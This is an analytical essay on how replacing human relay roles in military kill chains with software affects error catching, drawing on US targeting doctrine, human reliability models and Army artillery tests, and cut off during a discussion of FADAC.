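# What removing intermediate human roles from kill chains does to error catching

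## Kill chains and the people who pass information along them

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, strikes it and assesses the result. Armies have long placed people between the sensor and the weapon to receive information, put it into another form and pass it on. They include radio operators, plotters, and analysts who turn a photograph into a database entry. Software such as the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, now does a growing part of that work. During combat against Iran in 2026, US forces relied on AI in sending more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes. The munition and target figures come from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control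 it* (Schogol, 2026).

Public argument about such software mostly concerns the person at the end of the chain, who decides whether to fire. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The people in the middle draw less attention, perhaps because their jobs seem only to add delay. But a plotter who hears a grid reference and knows that a friendly platoon is there can prevent a strike on it, even if no procedure calls for the plotter's opinion. As these jobs are removed, it matters more how often people in them catch such errors and what replaces that check.

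### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

The usual American list has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It grew out of a remark by Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, who predicted in October 1996 that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the surface of the Earth. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

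A strike in Baghdad shows how quickly the steps of a kill chain can happen. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the invasion of Iraq, a report came in that Saddam Hussein was in a particular neighbourhood of the city. A B-1 bomber changed course to attack at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target (Benitez, 2017, *It's About Time*). The strike did not kill Saddam, and American soldiers captured him that December.

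*Find* is the detection, in this case a reported sighting. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for targeting across the US services, staff classify each detection as a target that needs quick action, a target that can wait for slower planning, a target already on the plan, or not a target. If they cannot tell, they keep looking.

In the *fix* step, staff concentrate sensors on the detection. They should end up with a positive identification, a location precise enough for the weapon, and an estimate of how long the opportunity will last. In Baghdad, that meant narrowing the location from a neighbourhood to the coordinates of a building and confirming that the target was Saddam. In the *track* step, they keep watching the target. If they lose it, they must fix it again, and perhaps find it again. A man indoors is hard to track because a camera can keep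 the building in view without showing whether he is still inside.

*Target* is the decision step and involves much of the staff work. Staff confirm that the target serves the commander's objectives and that they may lawfully strike it. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and nearby buildings, clear other aircraft and troops out of the way, and obtain approval. In *engage*, the order goes to the crew, who must receive and understand it, while identification continues. *Assess* begins with confirming that the weapon hit and making a first estimate of the damage. Staff could confirm the hit from the crater, but not whether the right man had been killed, which was settled conclusively only when Saddam was captured eight months later. The bombs worked, but the mistake had been made in the early steps and none of the later ones stopped it.

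Short chains are not new. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2018 that a single aircraft with its own sensors and weapons may be able to perform all six steps of the chain, with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

### Who stands between the sensor and the weapon

In artillery, the observer can see the target but usually not the guns, and the gun crew can see neither the observer nor the target. Between them, the fire direction centre, a small team with maps and a ballistic computer, turns the observer's report of "infantry at this grid reference" into a bearing, an elevation, a propellant charge and a fuze setting for a particular gun.

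Air defence crews work from symbols on a screen. A battery is a unit with launchers and usually its own radar. A battalion headquarters directs several batteries and compares their reports. Much depends on how staff label each symbol. They use flight plans, the object's behaviour and IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

Planned strikes have the longest chain, and most of it is office work. Doctrine classes them as deliberate targeting. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025), deliberate targeting looks days or weeks ahead, while dynamic targeting, as in Baghdad, works on a timescale of hours. Titles and divisions of labour vary between armies, but a typical chain includes the following roles.

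| Chain | Role | Receives | Produces | Could notice on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | Observer | Sight of the target, a map, own position | A call for fire: location, description, type of fire wanted | Civilians or friendly troops at the spot; a first round landing far from the place requested |
| Artillery | Fire direction centre | The call for fire, gun positions, weather | Settings for each gun | A grid that plots on a friendly unit or on the observer |
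| Artillery | Gun crew | Settings | A loaded, aimed gun, then a round | A bearing unlike the neighbouring guns'; the wrong shell |
| Air defence | Radar operator | Radar returns | A track: position, height, speed, heading | Clutter, interference, one aircraft showing as two |
| Air defence | Identification staff | Tracks, IFF replies, flight plans | A label: friend, hostile or unknown | A "hostile" flying a published friendly route |
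| Air defence | Battalion director | Labelled tracks from several batteries | Orders to engage or hold fire | A track that only one battery can see |
| Air defence | Battery crew | Orders, the battery's own display | A missile launch | An order that does not fit the screen |
| Planned strike | Imagery analyst | Satellite and drone pictures | Annotated images, a judgement of what a site is | Signs of civilian use |
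| Planned strike | Target developer | Reports, images, database records | A target folder with aimpoints | Old dates, duplicate records, coordinates off the building |
| Planned strike | Vetting staff | The folder | A vote on its accuracy | A conflict with their own agency's reporting |
| Planned strike | Collateral damage estimator | Aimpoint, weapon, surroundings | An estimate of the risk to civilians and nearby property | A nearby building missing from the folder |
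| Planned strike | Lawyer | The folder, the estimate, the rules of engagement | Legal advice | A military purpose resting on thin evidence |
| Planned strike | Commander | A briefing on all of this | Approval, refusal or restrictions | A clash with other knowledge of the operation |

The jobs in that list differ in kind. A relay role is a job whose stated purpose is to receive, convert or pass on information between two steps of the chain. A formal check is a review that a written procedure requires and assigns to someone. An incidental check happens when someone whose stated job is only to pass on information catches an error. All three can occur in the same room. Working out gun settings is relay work. A rule that an officer must compare every grid with friendly positions before the guns fire is a formal check, and many armies have one. If the radio operator, while writing down the grid,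 recognises it as the village where the supply column stopped an hour ago, that is an incidental check, because no procedure called for it.

The job of vetting staff and lawyers is to check. Target developers are harder to classify, because they mostly move information from one record to another but also have a formal duty to correct some errors. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a developer who finds that the database coordinates lie more than one nautical mile from the centre of a facility must derive new ones and file a correction. No such rule covers other things a developer might notice.

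The difference between formal and incidental checks matters because formal checks leave written records. When a precise aimpoint turns out to be wrong, staff may not edit it; they must delete the record and create a new one with a new identifier. If a radio operator asks whether the target is actually the supply column, there may be no record of the question. Anyone who redesigns a kill chain from its written procedures will keep the formal checks but can drop the incidental ones without deciding to.

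There is still a case for removing the people who pass information along. They mishear digits and copy the wrong line, and there are never enough of them. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they lacked analysts to process it. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests that AI could eliminate the errors humans introduce into target vetting. But he doesn't measure those errors, and the algorithms he discusses there match weapons to targets and time the attack, which assumes the target has already been correctly identified. He also wants doctrine to specify the points at which a human must step in.

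### Which checks US doctrine requires

Written procedures describe the formal checks for planned strikes in some detail. Once a site, person or organisation has been nominated, target developers open an electronic folder on it, recording what it is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and what evidence supports this. Every command must then have an independent quality review. Reviewers return a failed nomination to its author with their reasons, while one that passes becomes a candidate target.

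The next step is target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind the candidate is accurate and current. The standard panel is the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles maps and imagery) and the National Security Agency (which handles intercepted signals). They review nine elements, including location, function, significance and sourcing, and each agency votes only within its own field. An agency may concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain if it lacks relevant expertise or intelligence. Staff may not record a missing vote as an abstention, and must tell the commander or the officer who validates targets that the vote is missing. In the 2016 standards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set a normal reply time of ten working days, or 48 hours for urgent requests, with about 20 candidates per session.

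At that batch size, vetting 2,000 targets would take a hundred sessions, so vetting done this way could not keep up with targets first found during the fighting. But planners can prepare and vet target lists years before a war, so this does not show that anyone skipped vetting in the Iran campaign.

Vetting is also optional. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed commanders to forgo it, but called that "not recommended" and warned that it could significantly raise operational risk. By 2018 they described vetting as an optional process for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with possible civilian as well as military uses. They advised against requiring it for every target because agencies have limited capacity, and vetting everything would leave too little attention for the risky cases. This is a serious concern, but the approach depends on somebody knowing which cases are risky,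 and a school that an old record lists as a barracks would not stand out in that record. The U.S. Marine Corps stated in 2025 that the officer who validates targets may ask for vetting, but that the joint standards do not require it.

Target validation, by contrast, is mandatory. It checks whether a proposed target serves the commander's objectives and may lawfully be struck. A candidate becomes a target only after an authorised officer has validated it, with a legal adviser's recommendation. Validation happens when the target joins a list for planning and again when it joins the list for attack. In dynamic targeting, it is the first part of the *target* step. Strikes with conventional lethal weapons also need a collateral damage estimate, which trained and certified staff normally prepare. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow the decision to be based on the numbers alone.

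All these later reviews depend on the folder. A lawyer can judge whether the site it describes is a lawful target, but is less able to check whether the description is true. The validating officer may see even less, because in the U.S. Marine Corps procedure the working group presents each candidate as a summary called a "baseball card". Shortly before an attack, staff should confirm that a planned target still contributes to the objectives and is at the location given in the folder, but neither check is quite the same as asking what the building is now used for.

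The intelligence behind a target can also become outdated. Commands set a cut-off date for it, after which the target should come off the list until staff vet and validate it again. Before that date, the 2016 standards call for fresh vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in what the site does, so an unobserved change does not prompt a new check. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a later edition of the standards, so the time limits and batch sizes may have changed, but the school still teaches vetting and validation as parts of the same process.

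A fictional target folder in the 2016 standards illustrates what a good reviewer adds. The target is an invented shipping company that serves as a front for terrorists. The imagery agency concurs, but comments that an "Unidentified Area" on one graphic should read "Recreation Area" and be included in the collateral damage considerations. Collateral damage is not one of the nine elements on the vetting list, so the reviewer noticed something outside the checklist while doing a formal check. Yet the folder's collateral damage field, a few lines from the comment, still reads that no considerations came in during vetting. That may be only a slip in a made-up example, but it shows that somebody would still have to transfer the comment to the right field.

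### The question in testable form

To test whether relay staff catch errors that nobody counts, researchers could run a batch of initial errors of known kinds (a wrong grid, a stale record, a friendly aircraft labeled hostile) through a chain with its relay staff, then through the same chain with software in their place and the formal checks unchanged. They would compare the escape rates, meaning the share of initial errors that pass every check and reach the weapon. If the relay staff only passed information on, and the software does no checking of its own, the two rates should match. If the rate rises when the staff leave, the increase measures how much their incidental checks caught beyond anything the software catches.

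Besides the errors that relay staff caught, an assessment has to count the errors they introduced by mishearing or miscopying, and the false stops, in which they wrongly held back a valid target or message. Suppose the staff used to stop fifty errors that now reach the weapon. If they also used to add sixty that reached it, fewer errors reach the weapon without them, but if they added only five, more do.

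## How a relay catches errors and how it adds them

The same radio operator may catch an error by recognising a village from its grid reference and, an hour later, add one by writing a 3 that the plotter reads as an 8. Whether the chain gains from having that operator depends on how often each happens and, less obviously, on how many errors reach the operator.

### What a catch needs

To catch an error in a message, a person needs some other source of information about what it should say. A plotter can check a grid against the position of a friendly platoon, because the platoon reported that position separately. A clerk who only types the grid into a form has nothing to check it against, and can copy a wrong grid perfectly without noticing the error.

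Much of the detailed work on people checking each other comes from nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) sets out THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method for estimating how often plant staff make mistakes and how often somebody notices. It also describes a check in an assembly plant that had stopped working. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own instructions, then watch the meter on the wrench while an assembler applied it. Instead, he asked the assembler for the figure, and the assembler pulled on the wrench while looking at the inspector, not the meter, until the inspector said that was enough. Swain and Guttmann estimated that the check would catch nine in ten wrong settings if done properly, but done this way it amounted to one person working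 unchecked.

An expectation may also cover only some errors. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a firm that prepares tax returns, which can correct a client's arithmetic but has nothing to compare with a false but believable record of expenses. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes false claims that break a rule of syntax or arithmetic, or contradict a well-indexed fact, from claims that take as much expertise to refute as to get right. Almost anyone can spot a grid reference with a missing digit, but spotting that a building listed as a barracks is now a school requires knowledge of the building that is not in the list.

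Large errors are easier to catch than small ones. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who sets up his test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments, so that all three appear to need adjusting. If the apparent fault is small, they assume that he adjusts the first instrument without suspecting anything and has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious at the second. If it is large, they assume a 90% chance that he stops at the first. These probabilities are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the general point that plausible errors are the hardest to notice.

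Comparing takes time, and some jobs require people to take that time. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a checker routinely monitoring another person's work misses 20% of errors without written materials and 10% with a checklist. They estimated 1% for checks in which the checker takes his own measurement. Plotting a grid on a map is closer to that kind of check than forwarding the grid is, so people who convert information may catch more errors than people who only pass it on. This holds only if the plotter has time to look at what else is on the map.

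Someone who notices an error must also be able to act on it. A radio operator who doubts a grid needs the authority to hold the message, or quick access to a person who has it. The operator then has to raise the doubt with whoever can settle it, usually the observer or analyst who made the report. In the fictional target folder described earlier, the reviewer's remark about a recreation area never got beyond the comments. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), which concerns checking loops in business software, multiplies the chance that a checker flags an error by the chance that somebody then repairs it. If relay staff notice 80% of wrong messages but get only 60% of those corrected, their catch rate is 48%. An army could raise that rate by training staff to notice more errors or by giving them a working line back to the observer.

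### The arithmetic of a single relay

Suppose that a share *e* of the messages reaching a relay is wrong. The relay catches and corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones, which is its catch rate, and garbles a share *r* of the right ones. The share that is wrong on the way out is then:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

The left-hand term is the errors the relay missed, and the right-hand term is those it added. The relay reduces errors overall only if *e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*r*.

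A relay that catches half of all errors (*d* = 0.5) and garbles three correct messages in a thousand (*r* = 0.003) can reduce or increase the number of errors, depending on how many it receives. If 2% of 1,000 messages are wrong, it receives 20 errors, catches 10 and adds about 3, so about 13 leave, or 1.3%. If only 0.2% are wrong, it receives 2 errors, catches 1 and adds about 3, so about 4 leave, or 0.4%, twice as many as came in. Even if it caught both incoming errors, it would add about 3 and so pass on more than it received. The relay breaks even when about 0.6% of incoming messages are wrong.

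These inputs and those in the examples below are illustrative, and none comes from a kill chain. The garbling rate is Swain and Guttmann's general figure for a slip in a routine step. For the catch rate, they cite studies in which industrial inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspecting was their job, so a relay with a different job may well do worse. The inspectors also found a smaller share when defects were rare, at 1% or less. If the rarity of errors reduces the relay's catch rate to 30%, its break-even point rises to about 1%.

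This is a good argument for removing relay staff. Better sensors and cleaner data upstream can make a useful relay harmful even if its staff work as well as before. A direct data link that neither checks messages nor garbles them would pass on all 20 errors in the first example and both errors in the second. The link is therefore worse than the relay when the incoming data are poor and better when they are good, so a force that does not know its incoming error rate cannot tell which is better.

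*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same formula for AI models that revise answers, written in terms of success instead of error. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after seeing a worked solution from another model, Mistral. On the second attempt, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Both baselines and both rates changed with the roles, so a catch rate for Llama, like one for a plotter, would mean little unless we also knew whose work was being revised and on what problems.

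Reitich also shows that before-and-after totals reveal little about how many errors a review corrects and how many it adds. In an earlier study, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 problems correctly, then 183 after reviewing its own work. It could have corrected nothing and spoiled 8 answers, or corrected 9 and spoiled 17. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each item before and after it passes through the relay. An army that kept only the final error count would not know whether its relay staff were changing nothing or were catching many errors and adding nearly as many.

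### Several relays in a row

Suppose 1,000 proposed targets, 20 of them wrong, pass through three human relays who each catch half of the wrong targets they see. If the relays miss errors independently and, for now, garble nothing, the number of wrong targets falls on average from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5. With only one relay, 10 get through. Even though each relay misses half the errors, removing two of the three raises the share of wrong targets that get through from 12.5% to 50%.

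Garbling narrows the gap between one relay and three. If each relay also turns three in every thousand correct targets into wrong ones, about 7.7 wrong targets per 1,000 get through three relays, compared with about 13 through one. Adding more relays of the same quality cannot bring the rate below about 6 per 1,000, because at that rate each relay adds as many errors as it removes.

The order of the relays matters too, because nobody downstream can catch the errors the last one adds. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, shows that a chain of this kind does best when the relay with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced goes last. For example, one relay might catch 90% of errors but garble 1% of correct messages, while another catches only 50% but garbles 0.1%. If 2% of messages are wrong at the start, about 0.7% are wrong at the end when the relay that garbles fewer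 messages goes last, and about 1.1% when the order is reversed. Clumsiness is therefore especially harmful in someone who retypes coordinates just before they reach the weapon, even if that person is good at spotting errors.

Relays also stop valid targets. If each relay wrongly stops 5% of them, three relays stop about 14%, or 140 of the 980 valid targets in the example, while one relay stops 49. The two extra relays therefore prevent 7.5 more wrong strikes but stop 91 more valid ones. Even with one relay, most stops are false, since it stops 10 wrong targets and 49 valid ones. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a real case of the same imbalance, in which a detector's flags on one chemical property were right only 28% of the time. If staff are wrong five out of six times they raise a doubt, a commander who overrules them will usually be right, and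 they may soon lose the authority to raise doubts.

If the relay can query the sender and get a quick confirmation, though, a false stop delays the strike instead of losing the target. This is another reason the line back to the observer matters. Without it, a relay who doubts a message must either cancel the strike or ignore the doubt.

### When relays miss the same errors

The drop from 20 to 2.5 relied on the relays missing errors independently. If all three read the same outdated record, the second and third are unlikely to catch what the first missed. Swain and Guttmann call this relationship dependence and divide it into five levels, from zero to complete. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five equations into one. If a checker working alone would miss a share *k* of errors, the chance of missing an error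 that the previous checker also missed is:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence. The chance of a second miss remains *k* at zero dependence, because the previous miss makes no difference, and is 1 at complete dependence. The five levels give these results for relays that each miss half of all errors on their own.

| Level of dependence | Value of *a* | Chance of missing what the previous relay missed | Wrong targets let through by three relays, out of 20 |
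|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Low | 5% | 52.5% | 2.8 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.3 |
| High | 50% | 75% | 5.6 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 10 |

At complete dependence, three relays let through as many wrong targets as one. Dependence does even more damage when the checkers are good. If three relays each caught 90% of wrong targets, they would let through an average of 0.02 out of 20 when independent, but 0.6 at high dependence, which is thirty times as many.

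Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when checkers have similar training, status and responsibility, and when their tasks are close together in space and time. Their example is a man checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column from top to bottom twice, he will probably repeat his mistake. If he adds from the bottom the second time, he has a better chance of catching it, but he can still misread a badly written digit in both directions. Waiting a day helps with the arithmetic, but not much with an ambiguous instruction he has misunderstood, because he will tend to read it the same way again. In a kill chain, a second analyst looking at the same photograph is a little like the man adding the column again, while a report from someone near the building is a different source of evidence.

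Dependence can also improve checking. A checker who knows that the person upstream is a novice may look harder, and rivals may enjoy finding each other's mistakes. Swain and Guttmann thought this was rare in power plants and left it out of their equations. They worried more about a checker who trusts a reliable colleague and so fails to see an error in plain view.

Swain and Guttmann said they chose the three middle levels because they gave believable answers. Yang and Park note that analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for over four decades. When Yang and Park estimated *a* from students running a simulated reactor, eight pairs of actions gave values from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions. Pairs that no student failed together would have scored zero, but the eight include none of these, so the range probably leans high.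 The students were also carrying out successive steps themselves, not checking each other. Still, the results suggest that the handbook's "low" level of 5% may be too optimistic for closely linked tasks.

Evidence on repeated inspection supports this. In an experiment at an electronics plant that Swain and Guttmann cite, the first inspection found 45% of defects and each of the next two found about another 15%, for a total near 75%. If the inspections had been independent and each had a 45% chance of catching any given defect, the three together would have found 83%. Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to assume no benefit from more than two checkers on a routine task, since later checkers expect to find nothing and may regard the job as make-work.

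Replacing several people with several programs does not by itself remove the problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. The correlation between underlying judgements was close to 1 for repeated runs of the same model and still about 0.6 for models from different families. In their statistical model, three checkers that each miss half of all errors and correlate at 0.6 would let through about 5.6 of the 20 wrong targets, almost the same as under high dependence in the handbook. The tasks had nothing to do with targeting, so the 0.6 may not carry over. But a planner needs some evidence before counting three AI reviewers as three independent checks. According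 to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, once the remaining errors lie in a blind spot that all the checkers share, reducing them takes new evidence, tools or expertise rather than more checkers of the same type.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how the arrangement of people judging projects affects how many bad projects they accept and how many good ones they reject. They compared two extremes. In a hierarchy, a proposal must win approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any of several judges can approve a proposal alone, so one that a judge rejects may still succeed with another. The hierarchy accepts fewer proposals than the polyarchy, both bad and good.

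A line of relays that can each hold a message is a hierarchy in this sense, even if nobody is called an approver. Removing relays makes it less strict. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which approve a proposal if enough members agree, and included the cost of evaluations. The results below apply their rules to the same relays, with a 50% catch rate, a 5% false-stop rate and no dependence between relays.

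| Who must pass the target | Wrong targets through, out of 20 | Valid targets lost, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One relay, working alone | 10 | 49 |
| All three of three | 2.5 | 140 |
| Any two of three | 10 | 7 |
| Any one of three | 17.5 | 0.1 |

The two-of-three committee lets through as many wrong targets as a single relay but loses far fewer valid ones. However, it needs three people on each target, which a force shortening its kill chain wants to avoid. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that organisations using the two pure forms usually end up with a suboptimal structure.

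The best arrangement depends on how bad each error is relative to the other, a point that *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) draws from Sah and Stiglitz's work. In the table, requiring all three relays instead of two prevents 7.5 wrong strikes and loses another 133 valid targets, so it is worth doing only if a wrong strike is at least 18 times as bad as a lost valid target. A force that decides how many people must agree has accepted some such ratio, even if nobody has written it down and many people would refuse to compare a bombed school with a missed rocket launcher. The ratio will also vary with the target. Wrongly holding fire on a fixed bunker may delay the strike by a day, while a crew that wrongly holds fire on an incoming missile may not get another chance.

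These rules also weaken when judges' errors are correlated. Li and Hai prove that as the correlation rises, a hierarchy approves more bad proposals and a polyarchy approves fewer good ones, until every voting rule performs like a single judge. They also find that if judges agree more closely on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can become weaker evidence that a proposal is good. A stale database could have this effect on a target list. Every reviewer who consults it sees the same tidy but incorrect entry and approves it, while a valid target with messy reporting is more likely to draw an objection.

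### Where the model fails in war

The relay formula is exact for a batch already counted, but using it to predict the next batch assumes that the catch and garbling rates stay the same, and in war they often do not. Haste affects both rates. If a surge of targets halves the relay's catch rate to 25% and doubles its garbling rate to 0.6%, the relay that reduced 20 errors to 13 now increases them to 21. So the staff may be most valuable on quiet days and do net harm during the surges the army hired them to handle. An army that measured them only in peacetime exercises would not see this harm.

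Delay can also make a correct message wrong. Even a strike as quick as the one in Baghdad leaves enough time for a man to walk out of a building. Each extra check gives the target more time to move, so a relay may add errors even if it passes on every word accurately. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) lists several things its model leaves out: effects like this, in which checking changes the later situation; items that are only partly wrong; dependence between checkers that share a model; and hostile signals.

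Deliberate deception matters more to an army than to a power plant. An enemy who builds a decoy launcher wants every observer and analyst to believe it is real. Checkers who make honest mistakes independently of one another may still all be fooled by the same good deception.

The averages can mislead too, because errors often share a cause. Suppose a single outdated source lies behind all 20 wrong targets, and each of the three relays either realises this or does not. The average is still 2.5 wrong strikes, but seven campaigns in eight would have none and one in eight would have all 20. The formula also counts every error equally, whether a grid is 50 metres off in open desert or lands on a hospital.

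The case for or against a relay depends on the incoming error rate, which is the hardest quantity to obtain. Factory inspectors can take a product apart afterwards to see who was right, but after a strike the evidence may be under rubble or in enemy territory, and certainty may take months, as it did in Baghdad. Planting known errors in the chain solves part of this problem, at least for the kinds of error that someone thinks to plant.

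## Artillery fire with fewer people between observer and gun

In peacetime, artillery is one of the few kill chains in which an army can measure errors precisely. On a practice range, surveyors know where the target is, cameras can record where each shell lands, and a test team can trace a miss back to the step that caused it. The US Army began doing this in 1969. Since then, software has taken over much of the work between the observer and the gun, first doing the calculations and later passing the messages.

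### A fire mission by hand

Before computers, a US fire direction centre was a few soldiers with a radio, a gridded chart, a map and books of firing tables. Suppose an observer sees enemy infantry at the edge of a wood. He radios a call for fire in short parts. He first says who he is and what kind of mission he wants, then gives the target's location, then describes the target and says how he wants the guns to attack it. The radio operator writes down each part and reads it back.

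The readback lets the observer catch digits that the operator misheard or swapped. In a six-digit grid reference, three digits give the distance east and three the distance north, in steps of 100 metres. Writing 374 for 347 moves the target 2.7 kilometres, while writing 354 for 345 moves it only 900 metres, to a place where infantry might still plausibly be. The readback does not help if the observer has misread his own map, because he hears the number he meant to send.

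The centre can also notice when an observer's message is incomplete. Army trainers in the late 1990s complained that many observers sent only a grid, so the firing unit lost time asking for the target's size, description and direction. But the soldiers did notice the gaps and ask about them before firing.

Next, a chart operator pushes a pin into the chart at the grid and measures the range and direction from the battery. The fire direction officer finds the same spot on a map of friendly units and boundaries, and decides whether to fire and with what. Many wrong grids can be noticed at this step because the pin may land on a friendly company, in a lake, beyond the guns' range, or to the south of an observer who says he is looking north. If the observer has sent his own position by mistake, the target pin lands on the pin marking him, provided somebody has plotted his position. But a wrong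 grid that falls in another wood on the enemy's side looks normal on the map.

Another soldier reads the target's altitude from the contour lines. If the centre uses an altitude 200 metres too low, it aims the guns at a point underground, and a shell falling at 20 degrees would hit the surface about 550 metres short of the target. Someone reading contour lines in hilly country is unlikely to record an altitude of zero.

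The "computer", then a soldier with firing tables and a slide rule, turns these measurements into gun settings, correcting for the weather. A second soldier works out the same mission separately, and they compare answers. This catches misread scales and arithmetic slips, but not a wrong grid, because both soldiers start from the same grid.

On a practice range, a safety officer calculates how far left and right the guns may point, and the lowest and highest elevations allowed for each charge. Soldiers check the gun settings against these limits before firing. This check catches errors that would send a shell off the range, but not errors that would send it to the wrong place within the range. In combat, boundaries and no-fire areas provide a similar check, but only for places that someone has marked.

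Finally, the centre sends the settings to the guns, and each crew repeats them. The section chief checks the charge and the sights. If there is time, one gun fires first and the observer corrects its aim. According to British Artillery in World War 2, a specialist history site, inaccuracy is a problem only when guns fire from the map, since otherwise the observer can direct the shells onto the target. The first shell also lets him catch a gross mistake, provided it has not landed on anyone. An army loses this check if it skips the first shot to achieve surprise.

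A gun crew can fire a dangerous shot even when the firing calculation is correct. In September 1989, a howitzer crew training in Oklahoma used the wrong powder charge and the section chief's check missed it, according to a news report that ArtyEngineer (2008) copied to a military forum. The shell killed three soldiers and wounded 24. Deseret News' *Errant shell kills 3 soldiers, hurts 23 in Oklahoma* reported at the time that it overshot the target area and landed 10 to 15 feet behind soldiers at a rifle range. The crew made the mistake after the fire direction centre had finished all its checks, so better data links to the gun would not have prevented it.

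### Where the Army's tests found the error

*Human Engineering Laboratory Battalion Artillery Tests (HELBAT)* (Horley, 1972) describes the first three in a series of Army field tests. The Army began the series because earlier studies had attributed more of the error in artillery fire to people than to all other causes combined. In the first test, battalions at Fort Hood, Texas, fired 155 mm howitzers at surveyed targets without adjusting their aim. Control teams repeated the survey and the weather measurements. A second fire direction centre processed the same information as the real one, and safety officers stopped each mission to check the sights before the guns fired.

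Observers caused 53% of the total error by misjudging the range, the direction or their own location. The fire direction centre added 26% through mistakes in plotting and calculation. Survey, weather measurement and the gun crews together produced the other 21%.

These figures are shares of variance, which is based on squared distances, so they overstate how much closer the shells would land if one source of error were removed. If the sources are independent, perfect work in the fire direction centre would leave 74% of the variance and reduce the typical miss by about 14%. Perfect observers would reduce the typical miss by about 31%. So there was a case for automating the centre's arithmetic, but a stronger one for helping the observer.

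The second test, in 1971, did that with a laser rangefinder. The observer measured his distance to two landmarks, and the fire direction centre drew an arc around each to find his position. As an independent check on that position, the centre calculated the angle he should see between the landmarks and compared it with the angle he had measured. The average error in the observer's position fell from 97 metres over 42 trials to 2 metres over 10 trials, and the average error in the target's position fell from 400 metres to 24. Ten trials is a small sample, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

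The fire direction centre could hardly have caught most of those 400-metre errors. A reported position a few hundred metres off usually looks as plausible as the right one, and the staff had no better measurement to compare it with. HELBAT recorded how far each step moved the shells, but not which errors somebody corrected on the way. In terms of the relay formula, it therefore measured the errors that reached the centre and the errors the centre added, but not the centre's catch rate.

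Horley also found that people processing fire missions performed better in every case when the guns actually fired. He suggested that seeing the results, and knowing somebody was measuring them, motivated people. If he was right, a soldier who only watches messages go past may do worse than one who handles them, and a test without live fire may underestimate how many errors the staff would catch.

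Counts of real accidents by role are much harder to find than these test results. The Mighty Ninth's *Artillery Incident Reports*, a veterans' collection from the Vietnam era, sorts cases by what went wrong, including wrong charges, miscommunication and data sent to the wrong guns. The original reports left out the units' names and went to all artillery units as warnings. The collection can show that these mistakes happened, but not how often, or how many similar mistakes people caught.

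In the same collection, an officer recalls giving permission to fire at a suspected mortar position "over some objections". Some of the shells landed in a refugee camp and caused civilian casualties. A radar fix on the mortars had been a major factor in his decision, and he says the mortar fire stopped immediately afterwards. He does not say why people objected, so their objections may not have been about the camp. But they did raise doubts before the guns fired, and the officer, who had the authority to stop the mission, trusted the radar fix.

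### What FADAC, TACFIRE and AFATDS took over

The Army's first widely used gunnery computer, FADAC (Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer), entered service in the early 1960s. It replaced the slide rule and firing tables, and did the arithmetic far more reliably than a tired soldier. Staff still listened to the call for fire, typed in the grid and read the results to the guns, so they could still notice an odd target, but they could also mistype a correct grid. In the second HELBAT test, FADAC computed every mission. The researchers dropped the second fire direction centre they had used as a control, but kept an electronic recalculation of what the remaining centre had processed. Horley gives no new breakdown of the errors, so the tests do not show how much of the 26% FADAC removed.

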